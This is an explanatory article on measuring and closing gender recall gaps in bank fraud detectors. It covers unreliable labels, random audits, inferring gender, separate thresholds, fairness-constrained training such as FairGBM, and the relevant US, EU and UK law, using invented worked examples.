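The true outcome can be unknown on either side of a fraud detector's threshold. Nobody checks a payment below the threshold unless the customer complains or the bank picks it at random. Above the threshold, the bank's response may prevent the outcome that would have shown whether the case was fraud. If a bank blocks a card payment, it can phone the cardholder, but some never answer. If it rejects an application for an account, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have misused it.

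Banks then have to decide how to label unconfirmed cases. Suppose the invented bank records every unanswered alert as fraud, and 4% of its false alarms go unanswered. That adds 150 false alarms to the women's fraud total and 180 to the men's. Because these count as caught fraud, women's recall rises from 60% to 65% (750 ÷ 1,150) and men's from 70% to 73%, though the detector has caught no more real fraud.

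More data of the same kind can't solve the problem. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves a version of this for banks that want to approve payments automatically. The payments a bank has just approved, whose labels haven't arrived, could all be genuine or all be fraudulent, and the bank's current records would be the same in either case. To tell which is true, the bank has to assume something about how current cases relate to past ones that it has checked.

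### Remedies and their costs

#### Checking a random sample

The cleanest remedy is to investigate some payments at random, whatever their score. This worked for the Swedish benefit checks because about 30% of claims contained an error.

Card fraud is much rarer. The invented bank passes 495,650 payments on women's cards, and 400 of them are fraud, so 10,000 random checks would find about eight. To find 100 missed frauds, the bank would have to check about 124,000 payments. At five minutes each, the checks would take more than 10,000 hours for women's cards alone. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) concludes that choosing all cases at random is impractical for any real fraud team.

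The bank can save work by checking suspicious payments more often and weighting each fraud it finds. If a payment had a 1 in 5 chance of being checked, a fraud found there counts as five. Suppose 240 of the 400 missed frauds on women's cards are among the 10,000 payments that scored just below the threshold. Checking one in five of those takes 2,000 checks and finds about 48 frauds. Checking one in 100 of the other 485,650 payments takes 4,857 checks and finds one or two frauds, each of which counts as 100. The estimated total is right on average, but finding one more or one fewer fraud in this second group changes it by 100. Even after nearly 7,000 checks, one standard error either side gives a recall for women of about 53% to 69%.

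Checks also take reviewers' time away from other work. Deng simulated random audits on three public datasets of card payments and cryptocurrency transactions. The best policies handled 67% to 84% of cases automatically, but the audits added 8 to 24 percentage points to the share of cases that people had to review. Auditing too few cases delayed the evidence needed to justify automation, while auditing too many overloaded the reviewers.

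Insurers face the same choice when they decide which claims to investigate. They usually pick the most suspicious ones. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that this can teach them the wrong pattern of fraud, and recommends choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their estimated risk. Suppose an insurer can investigate one of ten claims, where one has an estimated risk of 40%, one 20% and the other eight 5% each. The usual rule always picks the 40% claim. The randomised rule picks it 40% of the time, and each of the 5% claims 5% of the time. The insurer catches less fraud today but learns about claims it would otherwise never investigate.

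#### Letting some flagged cases through

Random checks of passed payments show how much fraud the detector misses. When nobody can confirm its flags, a bank can learn how many are right by letting a small random share of the flagged payments go ahead. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls this a control group. The outcome of each payment shows whether blocking it would have been a mistake.

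If the invented bank let 2% of its flagged payments through, that would be 198 payments, of which about 33 would be frauds worth some £4,300 in total. The other 165 would be honest payments that the bank would otherwise have stopped. The loss is small for a bank, but the bank would be knowingly exposing customers to likely fraud to measure its detector, and it should at least refund them at once. It can also limit the damage by letting through mainly payments with a low expected cost, as proposed in the 2021 paper, and weighting the results accordingly.

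For card payments, phoning the cardholder usually gives the same information as letting a flagged payment through, without the loss. Letting some flagged cases through suits account applications better, because the bank has no cardholder to ask. A bank could open some of the flagged accounts with a low credit limit and see whether they turn out to be fraudulent.

#### Bounds

A bank that can't afford checks can calculate the range of recall gaps consistent with plausible reporting rates. Suppose the invented bank is confident only that each gender reports between 60% and 100% of missed frauds. Women's recall then lies between 47.4% and 60%, and men's between 58.3% and 70%. The gap could range from 23 percentage points in men's favour to 2 in women's favour, so the auditor can't tell which gender is better protected.

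If the bank could show that each gender reports at least 80%, the range would narrow to between 5 and 15 points, always in men's favour. Calculating these bounds takes little work and shows what the bank needs to find out, but the bounds are only as reliable as the assumed reporting rates.

#### Correcting the labels

The other option is to estimate which labels are wrong and change them. The simplest correction is to divide the number of reported missed frauds by the reporting rate, as the second table did. This requires a separate reporting rate for each gender, which the bank would again need random checks to estimate.

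More elaborate methods relabel individual cases. In *GFLC*, Sulaiman and Roy (2025) link each case to the most similar cases and correct labels that look out of place, while also pushing the data toward demographic parity. They cite earlier research showing that forcing parity on data with wrong labels can make a model less accurate for the group whose labels were right, and can leave it less fair than a model trained without a fairness rule.

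Their method would be a poor way to prepare labels for a fraud audit that measures recall. Pushing toward demographic parity assumes that women and men suffer fraud equally often. If thieves target men's cards more, the correction would add false labels.

### How one detector misleads the next

Banks also train new detectors on these labels, so new models learn to repeat the mistakes of earlier ones. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) studied this using more than 500,000 real bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. They note that banks commonly reuse a model's rejections as examples of fraud.

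Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent. The model catches half of those and also rejects 5% of the honest applications, which is 4,950. If the bank records every rejection as fraud and eventually discovers the 500 frauds it missed, it has 5,950 applications recorded as fraud, 83% of which were honest. Measured recall is 5,450 ÷ 5,950, or 92%, but true recall is 50%. The next model trained on these records learns to classify people like the rejected applicants as fraudsters.

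Pombal and colleagues simulated four rounds of this, moving forward a month at a time. In each round, they set the threshold so that the model would reject 5% of the applicants recorded as honest. But many honest people were recorded as fraudsters, so rejecting them didn't count as a mistake. By the last round, the bank still believed its false-positive rate was 5%, while the true rate for older applicants had risen from 8% to 30%. The gap between older and younger applicants had also widened, and the bank couldn't see it.

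Setting a separate threshold for each age group, the method that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, didn't reliably help, because the rates the bank equalised were wrong. Discarding old training data brought the perceived rate closer to the true one but widened the gap between the groups. The simulation optimistically assumes that every missed fraud is eventually discovered.

If some frauds are never reported, differences in reporting between men and women also affect the training data. In the earlier example, 160 unreported frauds against men would be labelled as genuine payments in the next model's training data, but only 40 against women. The next model could then become worse at recognising those frauds against men, while men's measured recall still looked better than women's. An auditor who trusted the labels would report that men were better protected and might recommend a change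 that made things worse.

Fraudsters cause a further distortion by adapting. Pombal and colleagues simulated this in another experiment by giving their models two extra features that made fraud easy to spot in one group, then making those features useless. The models that had looked best before the change were neither the most accurate nor the fairest afterwards, because they had relied on those two features and failed to learn others that still worked.

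### Why the bank may not know who is a woman

Testing for recall parity requires the gender of every defrauded customer, which a card payment doesn't include. The payment histories that Han and colleagues use, for example, contain only amounts, times, and details of the payment, device and network. A shop or payment company may know only the name on the card. The bank that issued the card usually knows more, because it has to verify customers' identities and a passport lists the holder's sex, but the team that runs the detector may not have access to those records. Kamalaruban and colleagues say that privacy concerns and regulation often restrict such access.

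Laws on gender data differ from place to place. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data on health, ethnicity and religion, among other things, but not gender, so a firm can hold gender data if it has a lawful reason and collects no more than it needs. In January 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled against a French rail ticket seller that made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", because the company didn't need a title to sell a ticket. The court also mentioned the risk of discrimination based on gender identity. A bank that wants gender data for a fairness audit would face less legal risk if it explained the purpose and made the question optional, though the customers who answer may differ from those who don't.

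In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask credit applicants their sex. It lets them offer an optional title such as Ms or Mr, requires mortgage lenders to ask, and makes an exception for lenders that are testing their own compliance. The rule is meant to stop lenders from discriminating, but it also makes it harder for a card issuer to find out whether it does. It covers credit and not ordinary debit accounts. (Whether a bank may use gender in its decisions is a separate question.)

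When customers' gender is unknown, one option is to match them with a database that records sex. The Federal Reserve did this with Social Security records for its 2007 study of credit scores, but few private firms could do the same.

#### Guessing from first names

When gender isn't recorded, many analysts guess it by looking up each customer's first name in a list that shows how often the name belongs to women. Susan is easy to classify, but Robin could be either, and Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. Misspelled, rare and foreign names may not be on the list.

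Random errors in recorded gender make the recall gap look smaller. Suppose 10% of the frauds that the invented bank files under women's names were really against men, and 10% of those filed under men's names were really against women. Women's recall would appear to be 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 70%, or 61%, and men's would appear to be 69%. The measured gap would be 8 points instead of 10.

The errors are unlikely to be random, though, because customers with unusual names differ from other customers in other ways. Suppose the list covers 700 of the 1,000 frauds on women's cards, and the detector catches 65% of those. The other 300 are on the cards of women whose names are not on the list, many of them immigrants, and the detector catches only 145 of these, or 48%. An auditor who drops the unclassified names will report 65% recall for women when the true figure is 60%, and will leave out the women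 whose fraud the detector misses most often.

Kamalaruban and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of two ways to use uncertain guesses about gender. An auditor can assign each person to their likelier group, or can split them, so that a fraud against a customer named Robin with a 60% chance of being a woman counts as 0.6 of a fraud against women and 0.4 of one against men. Splitting avoids false certainty about Robin, but both methods miss any difference in how the detector treats male and female Robins. The bank could ask a random sample of customers for their gender and see how often the guesses are right.

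#### Shared accounts

Couples often share accounts, and a customer may have extra cards issued for a partner or a child.

If the bank's records show only the main account holder, frauds can be counted under the wrong gender. Suppose 300 of the invented bank's 1,500 frauds "on men's cards" were really on extra cards used by their wives, and the detector caught 180 of them. Counting these as frauds on women's cards leaves women's recall at 60% (780 of 1,300) but raises men's to 72.5% (870 of 1,200), so the gap becomes 12.5 points. Banks can largely avoid this error by recording the gender of each card's user, since an extra card normally carries its user's own name. Even that may not work for a joint account that both partners use through one login.

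#### People who are neither male nor female

A comparison between men and women leaves out people whose records show neither gender. Some countries officially recognise such people, including Germany, which has allowed the entry "divers" in its civil register since 2018.

In the 2021 census of England and Wales, about 30,000 people, or 0.06% of those aged 16 and over, described themselves as non-binary. If they suffered fraud at the average rate, a bank with 2,500 recorded frauds would have one or two against non-binary customers, too few for any statistical test of the detector's recall for this group.

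Van der Pol's audit of a telecom company counted customers of unknown gender as women. Merging such a small group with a larger one makes little difference to the larger group's result but hides the smaller group's. It also mixes two kinds of record, since "unknown" often just means that nobody filled in the box. A bank can keep the categories separate, pool several years of data and read the individual cases. A handful of cases can't give a reliable rate, but they can reveal a specific fault, such as an identity check that fails whenever the title on an account doesn't match the passport.

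### Gaps inside each gender

Even with perfect labels and gender records, comparing all women with all men can hide large differences. In this invented example, each of the four groups suffers 500 frauds.

| Frauds caught | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 375 (75%) | 275 (55%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) |
| 65 and over | 275 (55%) | 375 (75%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) |
| All ages | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 1,300 of 2,000 (65%) |

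The detector passes a recall parity test by gender and another by age, but its recall is 20 percentage points lower for fraud against older women than for fraud against older men. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* calls this gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one side. Kamalaruban and colleagues compared only women and men, and left combinations of characteristics to later research.

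Older women are an obvious group to check, because some kinds of fraud affect them heavily. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* found that the odds of having been defrauded were about 3.5 times as high for women as for men, although the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 10.84. This result doesn't show whether banks catch less of the fraud against women. But a detector trained on all customers may have been trained on few examples of scams that target older women, and it may miss many of them if they consist of ordinary-looking transfers to a new "friend".

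An auditor can't check every combination. Two genders, four age bands and a yes-or-no record of disability make 16 groups, and detecting a 5-point gap in each would take roughly 1,430 frauds per group, or about 23,000 in all. It's better to choose a few groups in advance, for stated reasons. For example, the ONS survey found higher odds of being defrauded for women and for disabled people, which is a reason to check disabled women.

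Smaller groups also make the reporting problem worse. If older victims report more of the frauds the detector misses than younger ones do, as the Which? survey suggests, the detector will seem to protect older women worse than younger women even if it protects both equally well. Before blaming the detector, the bank should compare older women with older men, whose reporting habits may be closer, and use some of its random checks on both groups.

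## Ways to close a gap and who pays for them

Suppose the invented bank has reliable labels and gender records, and its detector still catches 60% of the fraud on women's cards and 70% on men's. The bank can stop using gender as an input, set separate thresholds for women and men, train the model to keep the gap small, or get better information about fraud against women. Each option can narrow a recall gap in some circumstances, and each burdens different people.

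### Dropping gender as an input

Deleting gender from the model's inputs is the easiest remedy, but Kamalaruban and colleagues found that it didn't reduce the gaps in their card-fraud audit. The remaining inputs may still reflect gender. In the Alan Turing Institute's project with Mastercard, age, sex and ethnicity remained strongly related to the other features after the researchers left them out of the training data.

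An older experiment helps explain when deletion works and when it backfires. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022), Pombal, Cruz and colleagues took real applications for bank accounts and gave each one an invented group label, A or B, so they could control how the groups differed. They trained six kinds of model on six months of applications and tested them on the next two months, with a threshold that flagged 5% of honest applicants.

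In one version, fraud was two or four times as common in group A. The models wrongly flagged more honest people in group A and missed less of its fraud. Removing the group label was enough to balance both error rates. But the researchers had assigned the groups using only the fraud label, so no other feature could stand in for the group label once it was removed, whereas real payment records contain many features that can stand in for gender.

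In another version, fraud was equally common in both groups, but two extra features made it easy to spot in group B and were no help in group A. The models now missed a larger share of the fraud in group A than in group B, and also flagged a larger share of its honest applicants. Removing the group label widened the gap in false-positive rates, probably because a model with the label can learn to rely on the two features only for group B. Without the label, it relies on them for everyone and flags honest people in group A for patterns that don't indicate fraud there. If thieves' purchases on women's cards are harder to tell from ordinary spending, deleting gender could hurt women in the same way.

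In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained models on an American health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. With one threshold for everybody, their main model found 75% of the women's heart attacks and 89% of the men's, and the gap averaged 12.8 points over five runs. The model's score was a sum of separate terms, so the researchers could set every term involving sex to zero. This cut the gap to 4.3 points, but it also reduced the share of people without a heart attack whom the model correctly cleared from 67.9% to 64.8%, the largest drop caused by any remedy in the study.

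### A separate threshold for each gender

Hardt and colleagues proposed a method in 2016 that keeps the score and gives each group its own threshold. The invented bank can use it to close its gap by raising recall for the group where it is lower or reducing recall for the group where it is higher. The new figures in the table are also invented.

| | One threshold | Lower threshold for women | Higher threshold for men |
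|---|---|---|---|
| Women's recall | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Men's recall | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Frauds caught | 1,650 | 1,750 | 1,500 |
| False alarms on women's cards | 3,750 | 6,300 | 3,750 |
| False alarms on men's cards | 4,500 | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| Women's false-positive rate | 0.75% | 1.26% | 0.75% |
| Men's false-positive rate | 0.90% | 0.90% | 0.50% |

Lowering the threshold for women catches 100 more frauds on their cards but also stops 2,550 more honest payments, about 25 for each extra fraud caught. Nine in ten flags on women's cards are then false alarms. Before the change, honest women faced fewer false alarms than honest men, but afterwards their payments are 1.4 times as likely to be stopped as honest men's.

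Raising the men's threshold also produces recall parity, but the bank misses 150 more frauds on men's cards and no woman is better protected. Philosophers call this levelling down. It spares honest men 2,000 false alarms, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted parity in order to protect women from fraud. Recall parity alone can't rule it out, because the criterion depends only on the difference between the two groups' recall.

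#### Thresholds by country

At least one study has tested group thresholds on real payment fraud, though the groups were countries rather than genders. In *Multiple Attribute Fairness* (2022), M Y, Ravindran and colleagues at the software company Adobe used a private dataset of online transactions. Their model had much higher error rates for some countries than for others, even though country was not an input.

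One method tests thresholds in small steps, such as every 0.01 from 0.60 to 0.90, and calculates each country's error rates at each one. It discards any threshold that would put a country's false-positive rate more than two standard deviations above the average for all countries. For each country, it then picks the remaining threshold that best balances precision and recall, and it repeats the process until every country is within the limits. A business can apply the limits to false-positive rates, recall or both.

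The country thresholds considerably reduced the differences. The paper also compares the method with equalised odds, using the country with the most transactions as one group and all the others as the second.

| | Recall for the two groups | False-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Country thresholds | 65.1% and 75.4% | 0.10% and 0.09% |
| Equalised odds | 69.4% and 71.8% | 1.0% and 0.9% |

The two methods' results are very different, although M Y and colleagues describe them as similar. The country thresholds left a recall gap of 10 points. Equalised odds reduced the gap to 2.4 points, but there were about ten times as many false alarms and one group's recall fell.

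The two-standard-deviation limit also cannot detect a gap between women and men. With only two groups, each rate is always exactly one standard deviation from their average, so a detector that caught 90% of fraud against men and none against women would pass. The paper does note that the measure needs many groups to be meaningful.

#### Later results

Newer evidence on group thresholds comes from outside fraud, in the heart study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues. They set separate thresholds for men and women, aiming for about 85% recall in each group, which cut the recall gap from 12.8 points to 1.3. Recall rose about 10 points for women and fell about 4 for men, so the gap closed partly by levelling down. The false-positive gap also nearly vanished, because the single threshold had produced a higher false-positive rate for men. However, the precision gap grew from 3.8 points to 7.0.

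In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) used a standard tool to set group thresholds on data about crime, income, lending, health and education. The tool narrowed 9 of the 14 demographic parity gaps above 20 points, but widened 3 of the 4 below 5 points. The other five large gaps also narrowed when Narla either ignored very small groups or set the thresholds on data that the model hadn't seen in training. The result matters for card fraud because the recall gaps in the 2024 audit were below 5 points with a common threshold, and a bank might widen a gap that small by trying to close it.

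Thresholds can also go out of date. Narla proposes keeping a running total of how far the gap exceeds a limit, with an alert when the total passes a set level. Suppose the limit is 11 points, the alert level is 10, and the gap settles at 14. The excess is 3 points a month, so the alert comes in the fourth month. A bank whose fraud labels take four months to arrive would get the alert about eight months after the problem began. Narla tested the method only on a simulated change.

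### Who pays for the extra false alarms

Hardt and colleagues argued that equal opportunity shifts the burden of an inaccurate score to the organisation that can improve it. In lending, lowering a group's threshold doesn't cause any of its good applicants to lose a loan.

In card fraud, by contrast, the invented bank's lower threshold for women helps the victims of 100 frauds and stops 2,550 honest payments, all on women's cards. Suppose each false alarm costs the bank £2.50 in staff time and lost fees, and the bank refunds every missed fraud. The 100 extra frauds it catches would have cost it £50 each.

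- The bank spends £6,375 on the extra false alarms and saves £5,000 in refunds, so it loses £1,375.
- If a wrongly stopped payment costs a customer £2 worth of time and embarrassment, honest women lose £5,100.

Honest women therefore pay nearly four times as much as the bank. Women as a group benefit overall only if catching a fraud saves its victim more than £51 worth of trouble, not counting the refunded money. That is plausible for a victim who would otherwise have to cancel a card and argue with the bank, but less so for one who would get an instant refund.

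#### Whether the bank still has a reason to improve

The parity rule still gives the bank an extra incentive to buy better data, though a weaker one. Suppose better data would let the bank catch 70% of the fraud on women's cards with 4,500 false alarms, about the same false-positive rate as on men's. Without the rule, the bank would gain £5,000 from catching more fraud and lose £1,875 on 750 more false alarms, a net gain of £3,125. With the rule, the bank already has to catch 70% of the fraud, so the data would cut false alarms by 1,800 and save £4,500. If the data cost £4,000, the bank would buy it only under the rule.

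The 2016 argument is also right about the direction of the bank's incentive in card fraud, but the rule increases that incentive by only £1,375, the amount the bank loses by complying. The much larger cost to honest women doesn't appear in the bank's accounts.

False alarms can also cost the bank money because some wrongly stopped customers leave. Pombal and colleagues write that a bank may lose more from these departures than it gains by detecting fraud. If one wrongly stopped customer in 100 left, and the bank would have earned £300 from her, each false alarm would cost the bank another £3 on average.

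But a higher cost per false alarm also makes levelling down more attractive. Suppose the 150 frauds that a higher men's threshold would miss average £100. At £2.50 per false alarm, closing the gap by raising the men's threshold costs the bank £10,000, while lowering the women's threshold costs £1,375. At £5.50, raising the men's threshold costs £4,000 and lowering the women's costs £9,025. The two options cost the same at about £4.40 per false alarm. A bank that puts a high cost on false alarms and must only make the two recalls equal could therefore find it cheapest to protect men less. A sensible rule would forbid lowering any group's recall.

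A bank can also close a recall gap by paying for better data instead of stopping more honest payments. This is the best outcome, but recall parity doesn't require it. A regulator could strengthen the incentive to improve the data by making banks compensate customers for false alarms, or by also capping the false-positive rate for each gender.

The bank can also make false alarms less of a nuisance. If the customer can approve a payment with one tap on her phone, a false alarm might cost her 20p instead of £2, and catching a fraud would have to spare its victim only about £5 of trouble to justify the false alarms. This works badly for customers without a smartphone, and for scams, in which the customer approves the payment because she believes the fraudster.

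### Whether fraudsters could exploit a laxer threshold

A bank with separate thresholds for men and women can treat two payments with the same score differently. Suppose the women's threshold is 0.03 and the men's is 0.045. A payment that scores 0.04 goes through on a man's card but not on a woman's. Thieves often buy card details with the holder's name attached, so a thief who knew about the thresholds could choose men's cards.

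Under the single threshold, the bank missed 40% of fraud on women's cards and 30% on men's, which gave thieves a reason to prefer women's cards. After lowering the women's threshold, the bank misses 30% for both, so an average thief would no longer have that reason and wouldn't improve the odds by switching to men's cards.

The danger comes from skilled thieves who can make their purchases look nearly normal. Their payments score close to the thresholds, so their choice of card matters. They would first have to discover the difference between thresholds, which they could do by trying small payments on many cards.

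Account applications are easier to exploit because the fraudster chooses the identity. Pombal and colleagues report that fraudsters tend to impersonate older people, who get larger credit lines. A bank that was wrongly refusing too many honest older applicants might raise the threshold for that age group, which would also let in more fraudsters posing as older people. If recall on 1,000 such fraudulent applications fell from 60% to 50%, the bank would open 100 more fraudulent accounts, even if no other fraudster changed tactics.

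Fraudsters may shift toward the group with the laxer threshold, but this doesn't rule out group thresholds, because a bank can keep them secret, check for the shift, and reset them. Still, fairness tests on past data don't account for how fraudsters would react, so the tests probably overstate how well laxer thresholds would work.

### Training under a fairness constraint

A bank can build the fairness rule into training instead of adjusting the thresholds afterwards. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) does this for gradient boosting, the method behind many fraud detectors. Gradient boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors.

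FairGBM adds a penalty to the errors that the trees try to reduce. If women are the group with the higher miss rate, the model minimises

ordinary error + λ × (women's miss rate − men's miss rate)

λ sets how much weight the gap gets in training, and it starts at zero. After each tree, the program measures the real gap, subtracts the tolerance, multiplies the difference by a step size, and adds the result to λ, which can't fall below zero. If women's miss rate stays too high, λ keeps growing, and later trees give more weight to fraud against women.

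A miss rate changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so it can't be used during training to work out which way to adjust a score. FairGBM replaces each miss with a smooth quantity, −ln(score). A fraud that scores 0.9 then counts as 0.11 of a miss and one that scores 0.1 counts as 2.3 misses, so raising a fraud's score always reduces the penalty.

Because the penalty subtracts men's miss rate, the model can also reduce the penalty by giving lower scores to fraud against men. Levelling down is therefore possible here too, though the ordinary error term discourages it.

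#### Results on fraud and on income

Cruz and colleagues tested FairGBM on real bank account applications. Because being flagged is punitive here, they aimed for equal false-positive rates across age groups rather than equal recall. The model could flag at most 5% of honest applicants. They trained 100 versions of each method and chose among them by a score that weighted recall at three-quarters and fairness at one quarter. They measured fairness as the lower group false-positive rate divided by the higher one.

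| Method | Recall | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient boosting (LightGBM) | 61.1% | 66.6% |
| FairGBM | 65.9% | 87.5% |
| Grid search over fairness penalties | 23.7% | 98.4% |
| Random search over fairness penalties | 37.4% | 84.6% |

If the two age groups were the same size, a fairness of 66.6% would mean false-positive rates of about 4% and 6%, and a fairness of 87.5% would mean about 4.7% and 5.3%. FairGBM therefore cut the gap to roughly a third without losing recall, while the grid search nearly eliminated it by missing three-quarters of the fraud.

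It's surprising that a constrained model would catch more fraud than an unconstrained one. The selection rule may partly explain this, because it favoured fairer versions of the unconstrained model even if they caught less fraud. When recall had 95% of the weight, the two methods' recall didn't differ significantly, though FairGBM was still fairer.

The closest test to recall parity between women and men used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Compared with ordinary boosting, FairGBM raised the ratio of the two genders' miss rates from 74.6% to 99.3% and accuracy from 81.1% to 81.7%, but took about twice as long to train. However, high earners are far more common than frauds, and a gap is much easier to measure and control when there are many positive cases.

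FairGBM's developers haven't settled whether it's better than separate thresholds. The FairGBM paper warns that adjusting a finished model can work badly, but its first author, André Cruz, co-wrote the 2023 comparison in which separate thresholds did at least as well as fairness training. FairGBM has a practical advantage, because the bank needs to know customers' genders only during training, not each time a payment arrives.

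#### Newer methods and levelling down

Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026) note in *OT-FairBoost* that FairGBM uses a smooth approximation of the miss rate, so a model can satisfy a constraint on the approximation without satisfying it on the real miss rate, and vice versa. Their method compares the groups' whole distributions of scores. When the groups have equal numbers of frauds, this amounts to sorting each group's frauds by score, pairing them in order and averaging the squared differences. If three frauds against women score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and three against men score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the penalty is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or 0.02.

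They report better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than the alternatives on benchmark data. But the penalty pulls paired scores toward each other, so it lowers men's scores as well as raising women's.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined how often fairness methods help one group by hurting another, using eight methods on 44 tasks, including predictions of income, credit and reoffending. Depending on the method, recall rose by a large amount for the disadvantaged group in 22% to 88% of tasks and fell by a large amount for the advantaged group in 25% to 63%. The methods that narrowed the gap most also tended to hurt the advantaged group most. In earlier studies of image and language models, fairness methods had lowered performance for all groups.

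Chen and colleagues then applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group. That group kept its gains, the other group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. The share of people with a positive decision rose by only 0.01 on average.

One more positive decision per 100 people is a small increase in lending or hiring, but it would be an enormous one in card fraud detection. The invented bank flags 9,900 of its million payments, so flagging one more payment in every 100 would add 10,000 flags, roughly doubling the total. Helping only the worse-served group avoids levelling down, but when fraud is rare, it adds many false alarms.

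### Better information about fraud against women

Only a more accurate score can raise women's recall without missing more fraud against men or stopping more honest women. This fits Elzayn and Goldin's finding that better accuracy reduced total unfairness.

The right improvement depends on why the score is weaker for women. The bank may have too few examples of fraud against them, which it can test by retraining the model on half of those examples. If women's recall drops sharply, more examples would probably help, and the bank could pool several years of records or share data with other banks. If recall barely changes, more examples would add little, and the bank needs new features.

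When Pombal and colleagues made fraud equally common in both groups, the models still treated group A worse because the two extra features did not help with that group. A feature that worked for group A would have addressed the cause.

The bank can look for such features by reading the 400 frauds it missed on women's cards. Perhaps many are grocery orders to new addresses, which it could catch by comparing the delivery address with earlier ones. It can also change which past cases the model is trained on. *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023) scores training examples by how much they help fairness and performance, and tests the idea on account-opening fraud. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) uses an easier method, giving fairness and recall equal weight when choosing the model's settings, because two versions of a model with similar recall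 can have very different gaps.

To get better information, the bank has to pay for data and for staff to study it, and customers lose privacy when the bank records their devices, locations and delivery addresses. The information may also help detect fraud against men, so recall can rise for everybody while the gap stays the same. That outcome would fail a parity test, but it's better than closing the gap by missing more fraud against men.

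### Whether the law allows separate thresholds

An honest woman whose payment scores 0.04 could complain that the bank stopped a payment it would have allowed from a man. A man could complain that the bank let a thief make a payment on his card that it would have stopped on a woman's. Such complaints are serious under American, EU and British law, but none of the three has a specific rule for fraud scores, so it is uncertain how a court would decide.

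#### The United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans sex discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. Regulation B counts "investigation procedures" on existing accounts as part of a credit transaction, so a lower fraud threshold for women's credit cards is probably illegal. The Act generally doesn't cover debit cards, but some states, including California, ban sex discrimination by businesses in general.

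American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means a neutral rule that harms one group more. M Y and colleagues left protected attributes out of their fraud model to avoid disparate treatment, but they then set thresholds by country, so the decisions still depended on country. A bank that did the same with gender would leave it out of the score but use it explicitly in the decision. FairGBM carries less legal risk because identical payments from a man and a woman get the same score and face the same threshold, although using gender in training could still draw a legal challenge.

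A recall gap under a single threshold is at most disparate impact, and federal enforcement against disparate impact has collapsed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B. It's unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The rule also narrows an exception for programmes that extend credit to disadvantaged groups, barring for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics in them, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't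 enforce disparate impact* (2026).

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued on 29 October to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Unless one of them succeeds, a card issuer faces more legal risk from closing a recall gap with separate thresholds than from leaving the gap alone.

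#### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Directive 2004/113 bans sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services in the EU. It allows different treatment only in narrow circumstances, and the Court of Justice has been strict about exceptions. In *Test-Achats* (2011), it struck down the clause that let insurers charge women and men different premiums on the basis of statistics. A bank would therefore have a weak case for using gender because it makes fraud decisions more accurate. The directive also lets governments adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to sex, but it doesn't clearly let a bank do so on its own initiative.

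Britain's Equality Act 2010 is similar but leaves more room for positive action. A business can't justify direct sex discrimination by showing that it had a good reason, but section 158 lets organisations take proportionate steps to help people overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic. A bank could argue that a lower threshold for women does this. But the lower threshold also stops 2,550 more honest payments by women, and a court might ask why the bank hadn't tried better data first. In April 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Act means biological sex, which can differ from the gender in a bank's records.

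Unlike the new American rule, EU and British law still cover indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. A large recall gap could be evidence of such a disadvantage. The bank could argue that preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but it would also have to show that its method was proportionate. That is harder if a better score was available at a reasonable price. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also expects firms to check whether some groups of customers get worse results than others.

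#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. A bank's card-fraud detector is therefore exempt from the Act's requirement to examine training data for bias, although the ban on sex discrimination still applies to it.

The exception doesn't cover every system described as fraud detection. The Act also lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits or to reduce or reclaim them. That could well include a model like Sweden's, which selected parents' claims for checks. The Dutch telecom model that van der Pol audited counted customers who couldn't pay as fraud cases, so it looks partly like a credit score, and it's unclear whether the exception covers such a mixture.

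An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027. Even then, the Act won't prescribe recall parity or any other fairness measure, so providers will have to choose which gaps to look for and defend that choice.
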